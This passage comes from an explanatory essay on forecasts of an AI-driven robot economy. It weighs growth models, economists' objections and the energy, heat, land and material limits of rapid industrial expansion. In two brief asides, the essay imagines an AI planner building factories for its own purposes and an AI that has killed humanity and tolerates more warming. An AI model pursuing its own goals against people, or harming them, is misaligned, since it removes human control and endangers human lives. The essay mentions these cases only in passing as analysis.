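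He also rejects algae as a power source, because they cannot generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or hold a stable large structure. One reader of *The industrial explosion* proposed using insects as raw material for larger bodies. A population of a thousand AI-designed "fruit flies", each weighing a milligram, would double every two days. After 100 days the flies would weigh as much as ten billion 100 kg animals, and they would then merge into living robots. But even if two kilos of feed made a kilo of fly, the last doubling would take a billion tonnes of feed in two days, about a third of the world's annual cereal harvest. The author who replied also knew of no case in which millions of small animals combined into a large one, and noted that bigger, more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce.

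### Molecular manufacturing

The fastest forecasts rely on molecular manufacturing, which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Machines much smaller than an insect would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded only where the design required. By repeating this step, the machines could build many kinds of objects, including copies of themselves.

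Such machines could be fast because they would be small. A machine's weight grows with the cube of its length, while the surface through which it takes in material grows with the square. If parts move at the same speed whatever the machine's size, the time it takes to process its own weight in material is proportional to its length. Making a machine a million times shorter, with the same proportions, would let it process its own weight a million times as fast. Drexler imagined a machine that copied itself in 1,000 seconds, so that one became 68 billion in ten hours. Packing the machines together removes part of this advantage, because those in the middle can get materials and lose heat only through their neighbours.

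The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought the idea impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling every atom near it, and that a machine would need more "fingers" to do this than could fit in the space. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were holding. He calculated that one machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material, so the proposal would be useless unless the machines could copy themselves.

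Drexler answered that cells already contain such machines. Enzymes join molecules precisely without a finger for each atom, and ribosomes build proteins by following instructions. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley accepted the example but replied that enzymes depend on water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his machines would work without water and would position molecules mechanically. They still disagreed about whether enough such reactions exist, and whether the reactions can be fast and reliable enough. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems.

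Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. IBM scientists spelled their company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and in 2012 an Australian-led team made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom placed in silicon. Chemists can fold DNA into chosen shapes, and some DNA structures can copy themselves if researchers supply the prepared pieces and control the conditions. In 2013, a team at the University of Manchester built a molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order. Each bond took about 12 hours, while a ribosome adds 15 to 20 amino acids a second.

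None of these devices comes close to a general-purpose factory that can copy itself. Ribosomes are strong evidence that molecular machines can build complicated things from instructions, but only from a narrow range of materials. Nobody has shown that the dry chemistry Drexler's proposal needs would work on a useful scale, or that it is impossible. Davidson and Hadshar put this technology last, after robot factories. However, one of them accepted in the comments on *The industrial explosion* that AI might skip the robots and go straight to this technology or to small-scale biotechnology.

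### Hanson's growth eras

History provides a more general argument for a sudden acceleration. In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson described the past as a series of eras with fairly steady growth, each much faster than the one before. According to the dates in Aschenbrenner's table of growth eras, which uses Hanson's figures, the world economy doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven or eight times in the farming era and three times in the era of science and commerce. It has doubled about eight times since industry became dominant in 1903. If eras tend to end after a similar number of doublings, another acceleration could come soon.

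Hanson also suggested treating commerce and industry as a single era that developed in two steps. On that view, the change from farming to industry shortened the doubling time 57-fold, and another change of that size would cut the present doubling time of 15 years to about three months. He suggests that emulating human brains on computers could cause such a change, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he expects an economy of these emulations to double about once a month.

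The AI Futures Project likewise argues that growth has accelerated by several orders of magnitude before and could do so again. Between the hunting economy and the industrial economy, the doubling time became about 15,000 times shorter. The algae economy, doubling twice a day, would be faster than today's by about the same factor. Reaching that speed would repeat the acceleration of the past two million years, probably within a few decades at most.

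The forecast rests on only two or three transitions, so it depends heavily on where a historian draws the lines between eras. Other economists see no separate eras. In their account, growth accelerated gradually because more people produced more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. The acceleration stopped in the second half of the twentieth century, when birth rates fell and richer countries stopped turning extra output into more people. AI and robots could restart it by adding researchers and workers, but the speed would then depend on how quickly factories could make them, which cannot be inferred from the historical record.

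## Why many economists expect slower growth

Most economists who forecast the effects of AI expect growth of a few percent a year, even if AI becomes very capable. Their main reason is that the tasks that improve least limit what the whole economy can produce. How much this would slow a robot economy depends on how much work only people can do, and on whether building factories requires that work.

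### Cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that a Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did when Beethoven wrote it. Factory workers had meanwhile become far more productive, and their pay had risen. Orchestras had to raise musicians' pay too, or lose them to other jobs, even though musicians weren't playing any more music per hour. Concerts therefore became more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching, nursing and other services that depend on people's time.

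Baumol's cost disease slows growth when people don't buy enough of the cheaper goods to make up for the fall in price. A growing share of spending then goes to services whose productivity has hardly improved, and the economy's overall growth rate moves towards theirs. American farms, for example, produce far more food than they did around 1900, with fewer than one in fifty workers instead of roughly two in five. But food has become so cheap that farming makes up only about 1% of GDP, so doubling its productivity again would barely change the national growth rate.

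Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines gradually take over the many tasks that make up production. Each newly automated task increases the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but the falling price of automated work reduces that share. The two effects can cancel out, in which case automation continues indefinitely while growth stays steady and workers still earn much of the income. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a working paper by Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Tonetti, notes that the earlier model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

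### If a third of the work stays human

Suppose a firm of 60 people makes 60 machines a month. Each machine takes a month of one person's work, divided equally between design, assembly and installation, and extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. AI then takes over design and assembly at almost no cost. If the 40 designers and assemblers leave, the firm still makes 60 machines a month, because the 20 installers can't install more. If all 40 become installers, the firm can make 180.

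If a share *h* of the work stays human and all workers move into it, output can rise to 1/*h* times its starting level. Output can triple if a third of the work stays human, and grow twentyfold if a twentieth does. An economy that doubled every year would triple in 19 months and grow twentyfold in about four years and four months. After reaching its limit, it could keep doubling every year only if the human share of the work halved every year. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large that share is and how long it lasts.

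Binder is optimistic about both. He makes the same calculation for one task in 20, and thinks people would probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by the time the machine economy had grown twentyfold. He also thinks factories might employ more people during the early boom, because physical goods would be scarce and making them would pay well.

The calculation optimistically assumes that workers are interchangeable. If the remaining twentieth of the work were aligning chip-making machines, former accountants would need years of training to do it, and the small number of existing specialists would limit how fast output could grow. But manufacturing, construction and mining employ only about one American worker in seven, so industry could also recruit people from other sectors. If industry doubled its workforce and people still had to do a twentieth of the work, output could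 grow fortyfold.

### Charles Jones's formula

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, since firms can usually replace a little of one input with another. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily they can do this. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is zero, the proportions are fixed. When σ is below 1, an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, as food has.

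*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes tasks in such an economy as weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones's favourite example is computers. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, its average since 1870.

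Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks unlimited and nothing else changed. In their model, output raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ is a sum with one term for each task, and each term is proportional to that task's share of spending. The power is negative when σ is below 1, so an unlimited task contributes nothing to the sum. If unlimited tasks accounted for a share *s* of spending, removing them and solving for output gives

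new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Unlimited cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only about 18%. Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from Jones's article, a 19% gain from automating half of all inputs, which fits the formula if σ is 0.2.

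These results are sensitive to σ. Unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 50% if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ were 0.75. One study that Jones and Tonetti cite puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.4 to 0.5. But that estimate describes how firms respond to ordinary price changes. If human installers became thousands of times more expensive than every other part of a machine, engineers would try hard to design machines that didn't need installing.

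The formula also treats displaced workers as idle. Suppose cognitive workers, who earn half of all pay in this example, move into the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there. With σ at 0.3 and the same buildings and equipment, GDP would then rise by about 48% instead of 18%. If investors also doubled the buildings and equipment, GDP would rise about 2.4-fold.

The table below applies the model to an economy in which people initially do all the work. It assumes the remaining workers have whatever equipment they need, and gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

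| Share that stays human | σ | Displaced workers are idle | Displaced workers take the remaining jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| One third | 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| One twentieth | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| One twentieth | 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |

Jones and Tonetti present the formula as a warm-up, and workers do move between tasks in their simulations of the future. The formula's small gains, which other writers often quote, are therefore a poor guide to what the full model implies.

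### How quickly people have handed over tasks

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The human share fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year, halving roughly every 41 years. An economy that doubles every year with a fixed workforce and in fixed proportions has to halve the human share every year.

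The estimate comes from ChatGPT. The two economists had it list tasks that an industry needed throughout the period, such as attaching tyres, and judge how far machines had taken over each one. They call the measurement "heroic". With σ at 0.3, they find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's figure, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

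Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been on the old trend. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, put this gain at 19%. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. In slides from May, Jones shows growth reaching 13% in a similar case, which would still mean a doubling time of nearly six years.

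Growth speeds up in both of Jones and Tonetti's cases because automation makes the economy richer, a richer economy pays for more research, and research leads to more automation. They measure the strength of this loop with a single number. Below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate if the population keeps growing, and above 1 it explodes. They get 0.95 for the historical pattern, which is the slower case, and 2.06 for the computer industry. Even the slower case is close to the threshold, and its growth rate rises very gradually to about 19% a year.

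They also vary whether humans keep doing some tasks permanently. If the historical pattern continues, this makes no visible difference to growth for the next 75 years. Current GDP figures therefore can't show whether the last few percent of tasks will ever be automated, even though long-run growth would be explosive if they are and under 1% a year if they aren't.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back, since automating those would be most profitable. He also suggests treating AI systems as a digital workforce that grows with investment, which would relieve the main limit on growth in the model. He hasn't built a model with these changes, and admits that doing so is far harder than suggesting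 them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, accepts the structure of the model but not its dates. The blogger expects robots to match a typical human at general-purpose labour around 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. The main evidence is that AI can complete ever longer tasks in tests by the research organisation METR. Those tests cover computer work, but Bayesian Investor simply asserts that the trend will extend to physical work.

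How useful the historical rate is as a guide depends on how many kinds of work new machines can do. Engineers had to automate 20th-century work one task at a time because machines like the combine harvester could each do only one job. If a robot could learn most manual jobs, it would automate thousands of tasks within a few years, and the historical rate would be a poor guide. If robots need separate hardware and years of testing for each kind of job, the slow simulation looks much more plausible.

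### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity, a point after which growth speeds up sharply and keeps speeding up. In his model, this happens if computers and software can easily replace other inputs. Well before it happens, spending should shift towards the products whose prices are falling fastest, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

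Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share of income had risen, as his model requires, but so slowly that the trend implied a singularity was many decades away. Similarly, Jones's slides show that computers' share of American income has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since the mid-1980s, even though computers have improved enormously.

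The results of Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that the information technology of recent decades wasn't leading to explosive growth, but weaker evidence about robots that don't exist yet. The tests can detect a gradual approach to explosive growth. But if machines can do nearly all jobs only after crossing some technical threshold, capital's share of income might rise very little until shortly before that point.

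### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, reached one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work. About 20% of American work, weighted by pay, was exposed to AI, and he assumed that 23% of that exposed work would be profitable to automate within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. He estimated that AI would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14%.

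20% × 23% × 14% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, over a decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives his estimate as about 0.07 percentage points a year. With some extra investment, he expected GDP to rise by around 1% over the decade.

The figures are all based on early AI tools. The list of exposed tasks came from a study of what GPT-4 and software built on it could do, the 23% from a study of computer vision, and the savings from experiments in which AI helped people write or answer customers. Binder, who does not name the economist, criticises an estimate of about 1% for in effect assuming that AI would keep its 2023 abilities for ten years. Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu with different assumptions and estimated about 0.7 percentage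 points a year, ten times his figure.

The tenfold gap shows how much such estimates depend on their inputs, but even the higher estimate would leave American growth below 4%. Neither calculation includes robots that can replace manual workers. Acemoglu's estimate implies that there will be no robot economy if AI stays roughly as able as it was in 2023, but he did not try to estimate how fast such an economy could grow.

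### Slow diffusion

Other sceptics accept that AI will keep improving but expect people to take decades to make full use of it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues this. It distinguishes four stages (inventing a method, developing products, first using them, and spreading them through the economy) and argues that each has its own speed limit. A hospital can't safely rely on a diagnostic tool just because it did well in a test, and a company may have to rewrite job descriptions, contracts and procedures before a useful tool saves it any money.

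Economists who expect slower growth point to the history of electric factories. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that still drove every machine through shafts and belts. Productivity rose little until they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building around the flow of work. The change took about 40 years. Jones adds the example of driverless cars, which still operate in only some places more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005.

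Binder replies that slow diffusion can delay an industrial explosion but can't stop it. A few more years hardly matter to him, because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks that AI able to do a whole job would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains, because an employer could give it instructions without reorganising the business. As evidence that AI can spread quickly, he notes that people adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet.

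Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that comparison. Surveys often count anybody who has tried a chatbot as a user, which may be free and take a minute, while buying an early personal computer was a serious expense. They prefer to measure the share of working hours people spend using AI, which they found to be small. This is a good reason not to infer the speed of factory automation from the popularity of chatbots. But the history of electricity partly supports Binder, because much of the delay in electrifying factories came from owners who already had a working steam-powered factory. New companies in a special economic zone would have no old layout to replace.

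If each new factory needed a year of adjustment before it worked properly, slow diffusion would reduce growth more than Binder allows. As with permits, a delay at every factory slows growth as well as postponing it, whereas a single delay only postpones it.

*AI 2027* avoids part of this problem because superintelligence arrives before most automation in its scenario. But Alexander admits in Astral Codex Ten that he doubts superintelligence could complete an industrial conversion in one year when a similar one took three in the Second World War, though he says he can object only on "vague heuristics".

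In a joint essay in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI able to do essentially all human work would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon, but they still disagreed about whether to expect that to happen.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments for and against the idea that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30% a year. At that rate, the economy would double every 2.6 years, which is still slower than the robot economy in *AI 2027*.

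"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" gives three main reasons to expect explosive growth. The most fundamental is increasing returns to scale. With the same technology, twice as many workers, machines and buildings can produce about twice as much. If the larger economy also does more research, its technology improves and output more than doubles. Growth accelerated in the past as the population grew, but this ended when birth rates fell. Companies might restart the acceleration if they could build AI workers.

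The AI workforce could also grow quickly from the start, because companies can spend far more on chips while getting more computing power per dollar. Finally, automating a large part of the economy within a few years would by itself raise output a great deal, even if growth slowed again afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what its owners want. They thought most were unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI and how severe the physical bottlenecks would be. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

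These odds assume a development that many economists doubt. Even so, some writers who rely on the same growth models are much more confident than these odds imply. The returns-to-scale argument is mathematically strong, but it holds only while companies can multiply every important input. If people or land remain essential, doubling everything else produces less than twice as much, and research has to make up the difference.

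### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, simulates several of these forces together. Companies invest in computing power, which, along with better algorithms, determines what fraction of tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. As in Jones's work, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the tasks still done by people limit the gains from automating the rest.

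With GATE's default settings, growth rises far above historical rates before AI has automated everything. GATE and the simulations by Jones and Tonetti differ mainly in how quickly the weak links disappear. In GATE, automation follows computing power, which has been growing several-fold a year. Jones and Tonetti base its pace on all kinds of automation over the past 70 years.

In GATE, investors foresee the future perfectly and put far more money into computing than real investors do, and Epoch AI warned users not to treat the output as a precise forecast. A larger problem for studying a robot economy is that GATE does not model robot production separately. In the model, enough computing power automates physical work along with everything else, as though the robots already existed and needed only better software.

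### Unlimited machines and modest GDP

Many of these arguments concern GDP, while a forecast of robot factories concerns physical output. The difference can be enormous. Suppose industry makes up 20% of GDP and robots make all its products unlimited. With σ at 0.3 and no other changes, Jones's formula gives

(1 ÷ 0.8)^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.10,

so GDP rises by only 10%. A country could have as many machines, vehicles and weapons as it wanted, while its economic growth looked respectable but not remarkable.

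Binder accepts that services such as babysitting and singing would become more expensive relative to goods, but says this would not stop physical production from expanding. His estimate of yearly doublings counts only physical output, and he doesn't convert it into GDP. Bayesian Investor makes a similar point about dementia care, which Jones and Tonetti list among the jobs likely to stay human for decades. A shortage of carers would leave many families worse off, but it would not prevent a company from opening another robot factory.

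But Jones and Tonetti's list also includes rewiring a renovated building. Factories and power stations need similar work, so if robots couldn't do it, machine growth would slow as well.

| Objection | Effect on GDP | Effect on machines and factories |
|---|---|---|
| Care, teaching and performance stay human | Holds down growth for as long as people want them | Little direct effect |
| Robots can't do some factory and building work | Holds down growth | Sets a limit that depends on the human share and on how many workers move |
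| Existing firms adopt AI slowly | Delays growth | A shorter delay if new companies build automated plants |
| Factories and power stations take years to build | Slows growth | Slows growth, though Binder's estimate includes construction time |
| Governments restrict robots | Slows or prevents growth | Slows or prevents growth |
| Land, energy or materials run short | Slows growth | Slows growth, probably more than it slows services |

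Robot factories aren't completely separate from the rest of the economy, because somebody has to pay for the machines. As robots and their products become cheap, an extra factory earns less, which is cost disease from the investor's point of view. Private investors may stop building long before engineers reach a physical limit. In a peaceful market economy, weak links in services could therefore slow the robot factories too, by limiting what people are willing to pay for their products. An arms race could remove this problem, as could an AI planner that wanted factories for its own purposes.

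### What economists forecast

The best recent evidence on economists' opinions is a survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, including AI specialists and prominent figures from other fields, as well as 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast American GDP growth and other measures for 2030 and 2050. They also made separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

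The rapid scenario describes abilities close to those a robot economy requires. In it, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial jobs faster than people. An ability counts only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as humans do now. The scenario describes what AI can do and leaves participants to judge how widely firms would use it.

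The Forecasting Research Institute's summary *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. If it happened, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% when they took all possibilities into account. They thought there was an 80% chance that growth in the rapid scenario would be between 1% and 7%. Even at 7%, the economy would take about ten years to double.

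The median overall growth forecast was 2.5% in every group, including economists and employees of AI companies. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Better AI might therefore change fewer people's growth forecasts than its developers expect.

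In their written explanations, economists mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, the decades it took to benefit from electricity and computers, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed country. Some argued that power plants, data centres and robot factories, the kind of construction *AI 2027* depicts, take many years to build. This is a strong reason to doubt very fast growth by 2030, but a much weaker one for 2050, because the rapid scenario leaves 20 years for construction after cheap and capable robots exist.

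The low forecasts for 2050 make more sense if the economists expected cost disease, political resistance or disasters, or if they didn't fully accept the scenario they were asked to imagine. Some mentioned war and social collapse. The published results don't show how much each reason affected the forecasts. The questionnaire covered GDP, productivity, employment and wealth, but not the number of robots or factories. An economist who expected robot output to double every year could still have forecast 3.5% growth, if robots and what they made became cheap enough.

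## Energy, land and raw materials

Every new factory in a robot economy needs a site, power and metal. Shortages of copper or transformers could slow growth within months. Sunlight would run short only after a decade or more of annual doublings, but good management could not overcome that limit on Earth.

In *AI 2027*, the robot economy runs on solar panels and perhaps fusion, strip-mines the seabed, and grows too fast to avoid pollution. The scenario gives a monthly count of robots and a rough tonnage of material in space by 2035, but no figures for the power the zones use, the metal in their machines or the land they occupy. Its most useful statement is that the robot economy would start to need its own materials and energy once it was as large as the human economy, and would have prepared by building mining equipment and solar panels. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar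 discuss resource limits in a single footnote. They guess that resources won't be a bottleneck, and call this an important area for further research.

### Ten doublings of world energy use

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at slightly over 600 exajoules. An exajoule is 10^18 joules, and a year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the average is

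600 × 10^18 joules ÷ 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^13 watts,

or 19 terawatts. A terawatt is a trillion watts, about the output of a thousand large nuclear reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, start from 633 exajoules, or 20 terawatts. The two figures probably differ because statisticians have several ways of counting nuclear and renewable electricity.

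Ten doublings would multiply power use by 1,024, from 20 terawatts to about 20,000. According to *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020), about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, which reflects roughly 30% and absorbs the remaining 122,000. People and machines would then use about a sixth as much power as the planet absorbs from the sun. This would take a decade at one doubling a year, or a little over six years at the seven to eight months per doubling implied by *AI 2027*'s summary number.

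Those dates are based on the whole world economy doubling, but a robot economy would start as a small part of it. If it used 1% of the world's energy when the zones opened, ten doublings would bring it to about 200 terawatts, ten times what the world uses today. Reaching 20,000 terawatts would take six or seven more doublings.

Energy use may also grow more slowly than output. Hein and Rudelle compared the two between 1960 and 2015 and found that

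GDP ratio ≈ 0.93 × (energy ratio)^1.48.

If that relationship held, an economy a thousand times as large would need only about 110 times as much energy, or 2,200 terawatts. But much of the growth in those decades came from services and better products, which take little extra energy. A robot economy would mostly make steel, machines and buildings, so its energy use would probably follow its output more closely. The 20,000-terawatt figure is still best treated as a high estimate for a thousandfold expansion, because engineers would have strong reasons to save power.

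### Heat from reactors and heat from panels

Nearly all the energy that machines use turns into heat, including the part that does useful work. Uranium and deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn, hold energy that would otherwise stay locked up. Releasing it adds heat to the Earth's surface on top of the heat from sunlight, and the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. The power that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. From this, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a formula equivalent to

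warming = 288 × ((1 + *Q*/*P*)^(1/4) − 1),

where 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvins (15 °C), *Q* is the power that reactors release and *P* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. For 20,000 terawatts of fusion or fission, *Q*/*P* is about 0.16 and the warming is about 11 °C.

Other simple models give similar answers. Hein and Rudelle's model implies about 13 °C, and *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) associates 12 °C of warming with 22,000 terawatts. These models rely on largely the same physics, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right about details such as clouds and ice. When Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against a detailed climate simulation of a much smaller release of heat, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Actual warming at 20,000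 terawatts could well exceed 11 °C.

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans. Heat would stop a nuclear-powered expansion long before fuel ran out. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the deuterium in the oceans, fusing all of it would supply 20,000 terawatts for about 25 million years. An AI that had already killed the humans might accept more warming, but its machines would have to shed their heat into hotter air and water.

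Solar power adds much less heat, because the sunlight that falls on a panel would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. A panel turns some of it into electricity, which turns into heat somewhere else, so the total is almost unchanged. Hein and Rudelle treat the extra heat as zero. Balbi and Lingam point out that panels are usually darker than what they cover, so the planet absorbs more sunlight. In their formula, perfectly efficient black panels add 30% as much heat as reactors of the same power.

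They call this a lower bound, since real panels waste most of the light they absorb. Suppose a panel turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity and reflects a tenth, while the bare ground reflected three-tenths. The site now absorbs an extra fifth of the sunlight, which is 0.8 watts of new heat for every watt of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity. Panels floating on the open sea, which is already dark, would add almost none.

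The table lists several ceilings on energy use and the number of doublings needed to reach each one from today's 20 terawatts. The warming figures come from Balbi and Lingam's formula.

| Ceiling | Terawatts | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables, if people keep most land for other uses | 23–114 | 0.2–2.5 |
| Reactors warm the Earth by 1 °C | 1,700 | 6.4 |
| Reactors warm the Earth by 5 °C | 8,700 | 8.8 |
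| Reactors warm the Earth by 12 °C | 22,000 | 10.1 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 | 13.1 |
| Reactors heat the surface to boiling point | 220,000 | 13.4 |

Davidson and Hadshar's range for growth in world energy use goes up to 10,000-fold. That would mean 200,000 terawatts, more than all the sunlight reaching the Earth. If that power came from reactors, it would be nearly enough to boil the oceans.

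Large errors in these ceilings hardly change the dates. Nachtrieb and Smith put the boiling point at about twice the power in the table, apparently because their model leaves out the greenhouse effect, but an economy that doubled every year would use up the difference in one year. They calculate the time to reach a ceiling as *k*/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to today's use. For boiling, they get a *k* of 10, so an economy would reach the ceiling in 67 years if it grew 15% a year and in 14 years if it doubled annually (an *r* of 0.69).

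The two authors emphasise the 67-year figure, which is misleadingly short as a forecast about AI. It assumes that all of the world's energy use grows at the recent rate of AI's electricity use, but AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. One of the authors also works at the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry had to move into space. The arithmetic is sound, though, and it applies to any robot economy, however it began, once that economy accounts for most of the world's energy use.

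### Room for the panels and factories

The lowest ceiling in the table depends more on politics than on physics. Hein and Rudelle take it from a study that estimated how much solar, wind and hydroelectric power people could produce while still leaving land for farms, homes and nature. The estimate was 200,000 to a million terawatt-hours a year, or 23 to 114 terawatts. The upper figure would support only two or three doublings of world energy use. Further growth would require giving up some of that land, building at sea or turning to nuclear reactors.

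Without such restrictions there is much more room for panels, but still a limit. Averaged over day, night and weather, each square metre of the Earth's surface receives about 190 watts of sunlight, and a 25% efficient panel converts about 47 of those watts into electricity. To supply 20,000 terawatts, panels would have to cover about 425 million square kilometres, which is more than the area of all the oceans and over 80% of the planet's surface.

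That is too pessimistic in one respect, because electric machines avoid much of the waste in today's energy supply, two-thirds of which is lost as heat, according to the think tank Ember's foreword to the Energy Institute's review. If a third as much power could do the same work, the panels would need about 140 million square kilometres, roughly the Earth's whole land area. Using solar power to run a world economy ten doublings larger than today's would therefore leave little space for anything else, unless many of the panels were at sea.

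In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the robot economy has about 20 months, from mid-2028 to early 2030, to fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. With a doubling time of about seven and a half months, industry doubles 2.6 times in that period and becomes about six times as large.

The scenario gives no starting area for the zones. If they already covered 100,000 square kilometres in mid-2028, about the size of South Korea, sixfold growth would bring them to about 600,000 square kilometres, or less than 0.2% of the ocean. To fill a tenth of the ocean, they would have to grow 360-fold in 20 months, doubling about every ten weeks.

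Falling costs could shorten the doubling time, as Wright's law implies. If every three doublings halve both the cost and the doubling time, eight and a half doublings take 32 months rather than the scenario's 20. The robot economy then fills a tenth of the ocean in early 2031, about a year later than in the scenario. This estimate still favors the scenario, because the starting area is a guess and probably too high.

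Covering a tenth of the ocean with solar panels would take 360 billion tonnes of glass, metal and plastic, assuming ten kilograms a square metre, roughly the weight of an ordinary panel today. That excludes anything needed to keep the panels afloat. Humanity currently extracts about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, including sand, fuel, crops and timber. The array would generate about 1,700 terawatts, 85 times the world's present energy use, and *AI 2027*'s growth figures for 2028 give no reason to think the robot economy could use that much power within two years.

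### Metal in twelve million robots

The robots need little metal. The table below assumes that the 12 million robots the zones make in a year are all humanoids, each with 50 kg of steel, 5 kg of copper and 3.5 kg of rare-earth magnets. The magnets are for the joint motors, and most industry estimates are between 2 and 4 kg per humanoid. The world output figures are approximate, especially for magnets.

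| Material | 12 million robots | World output per year | Share | Annual doublings until robots need all of today's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 600,000 tonnes | 1.85 billion tonnes | 0.03% | 11.6 |
| Copper | 60,000 tonnes | 23 million tonnes (mined) | 0.3% | 8.6 |
| Rare-earth magnets | 42,000 tonnes | 250,000 tonnes | 17% | 2.6 |

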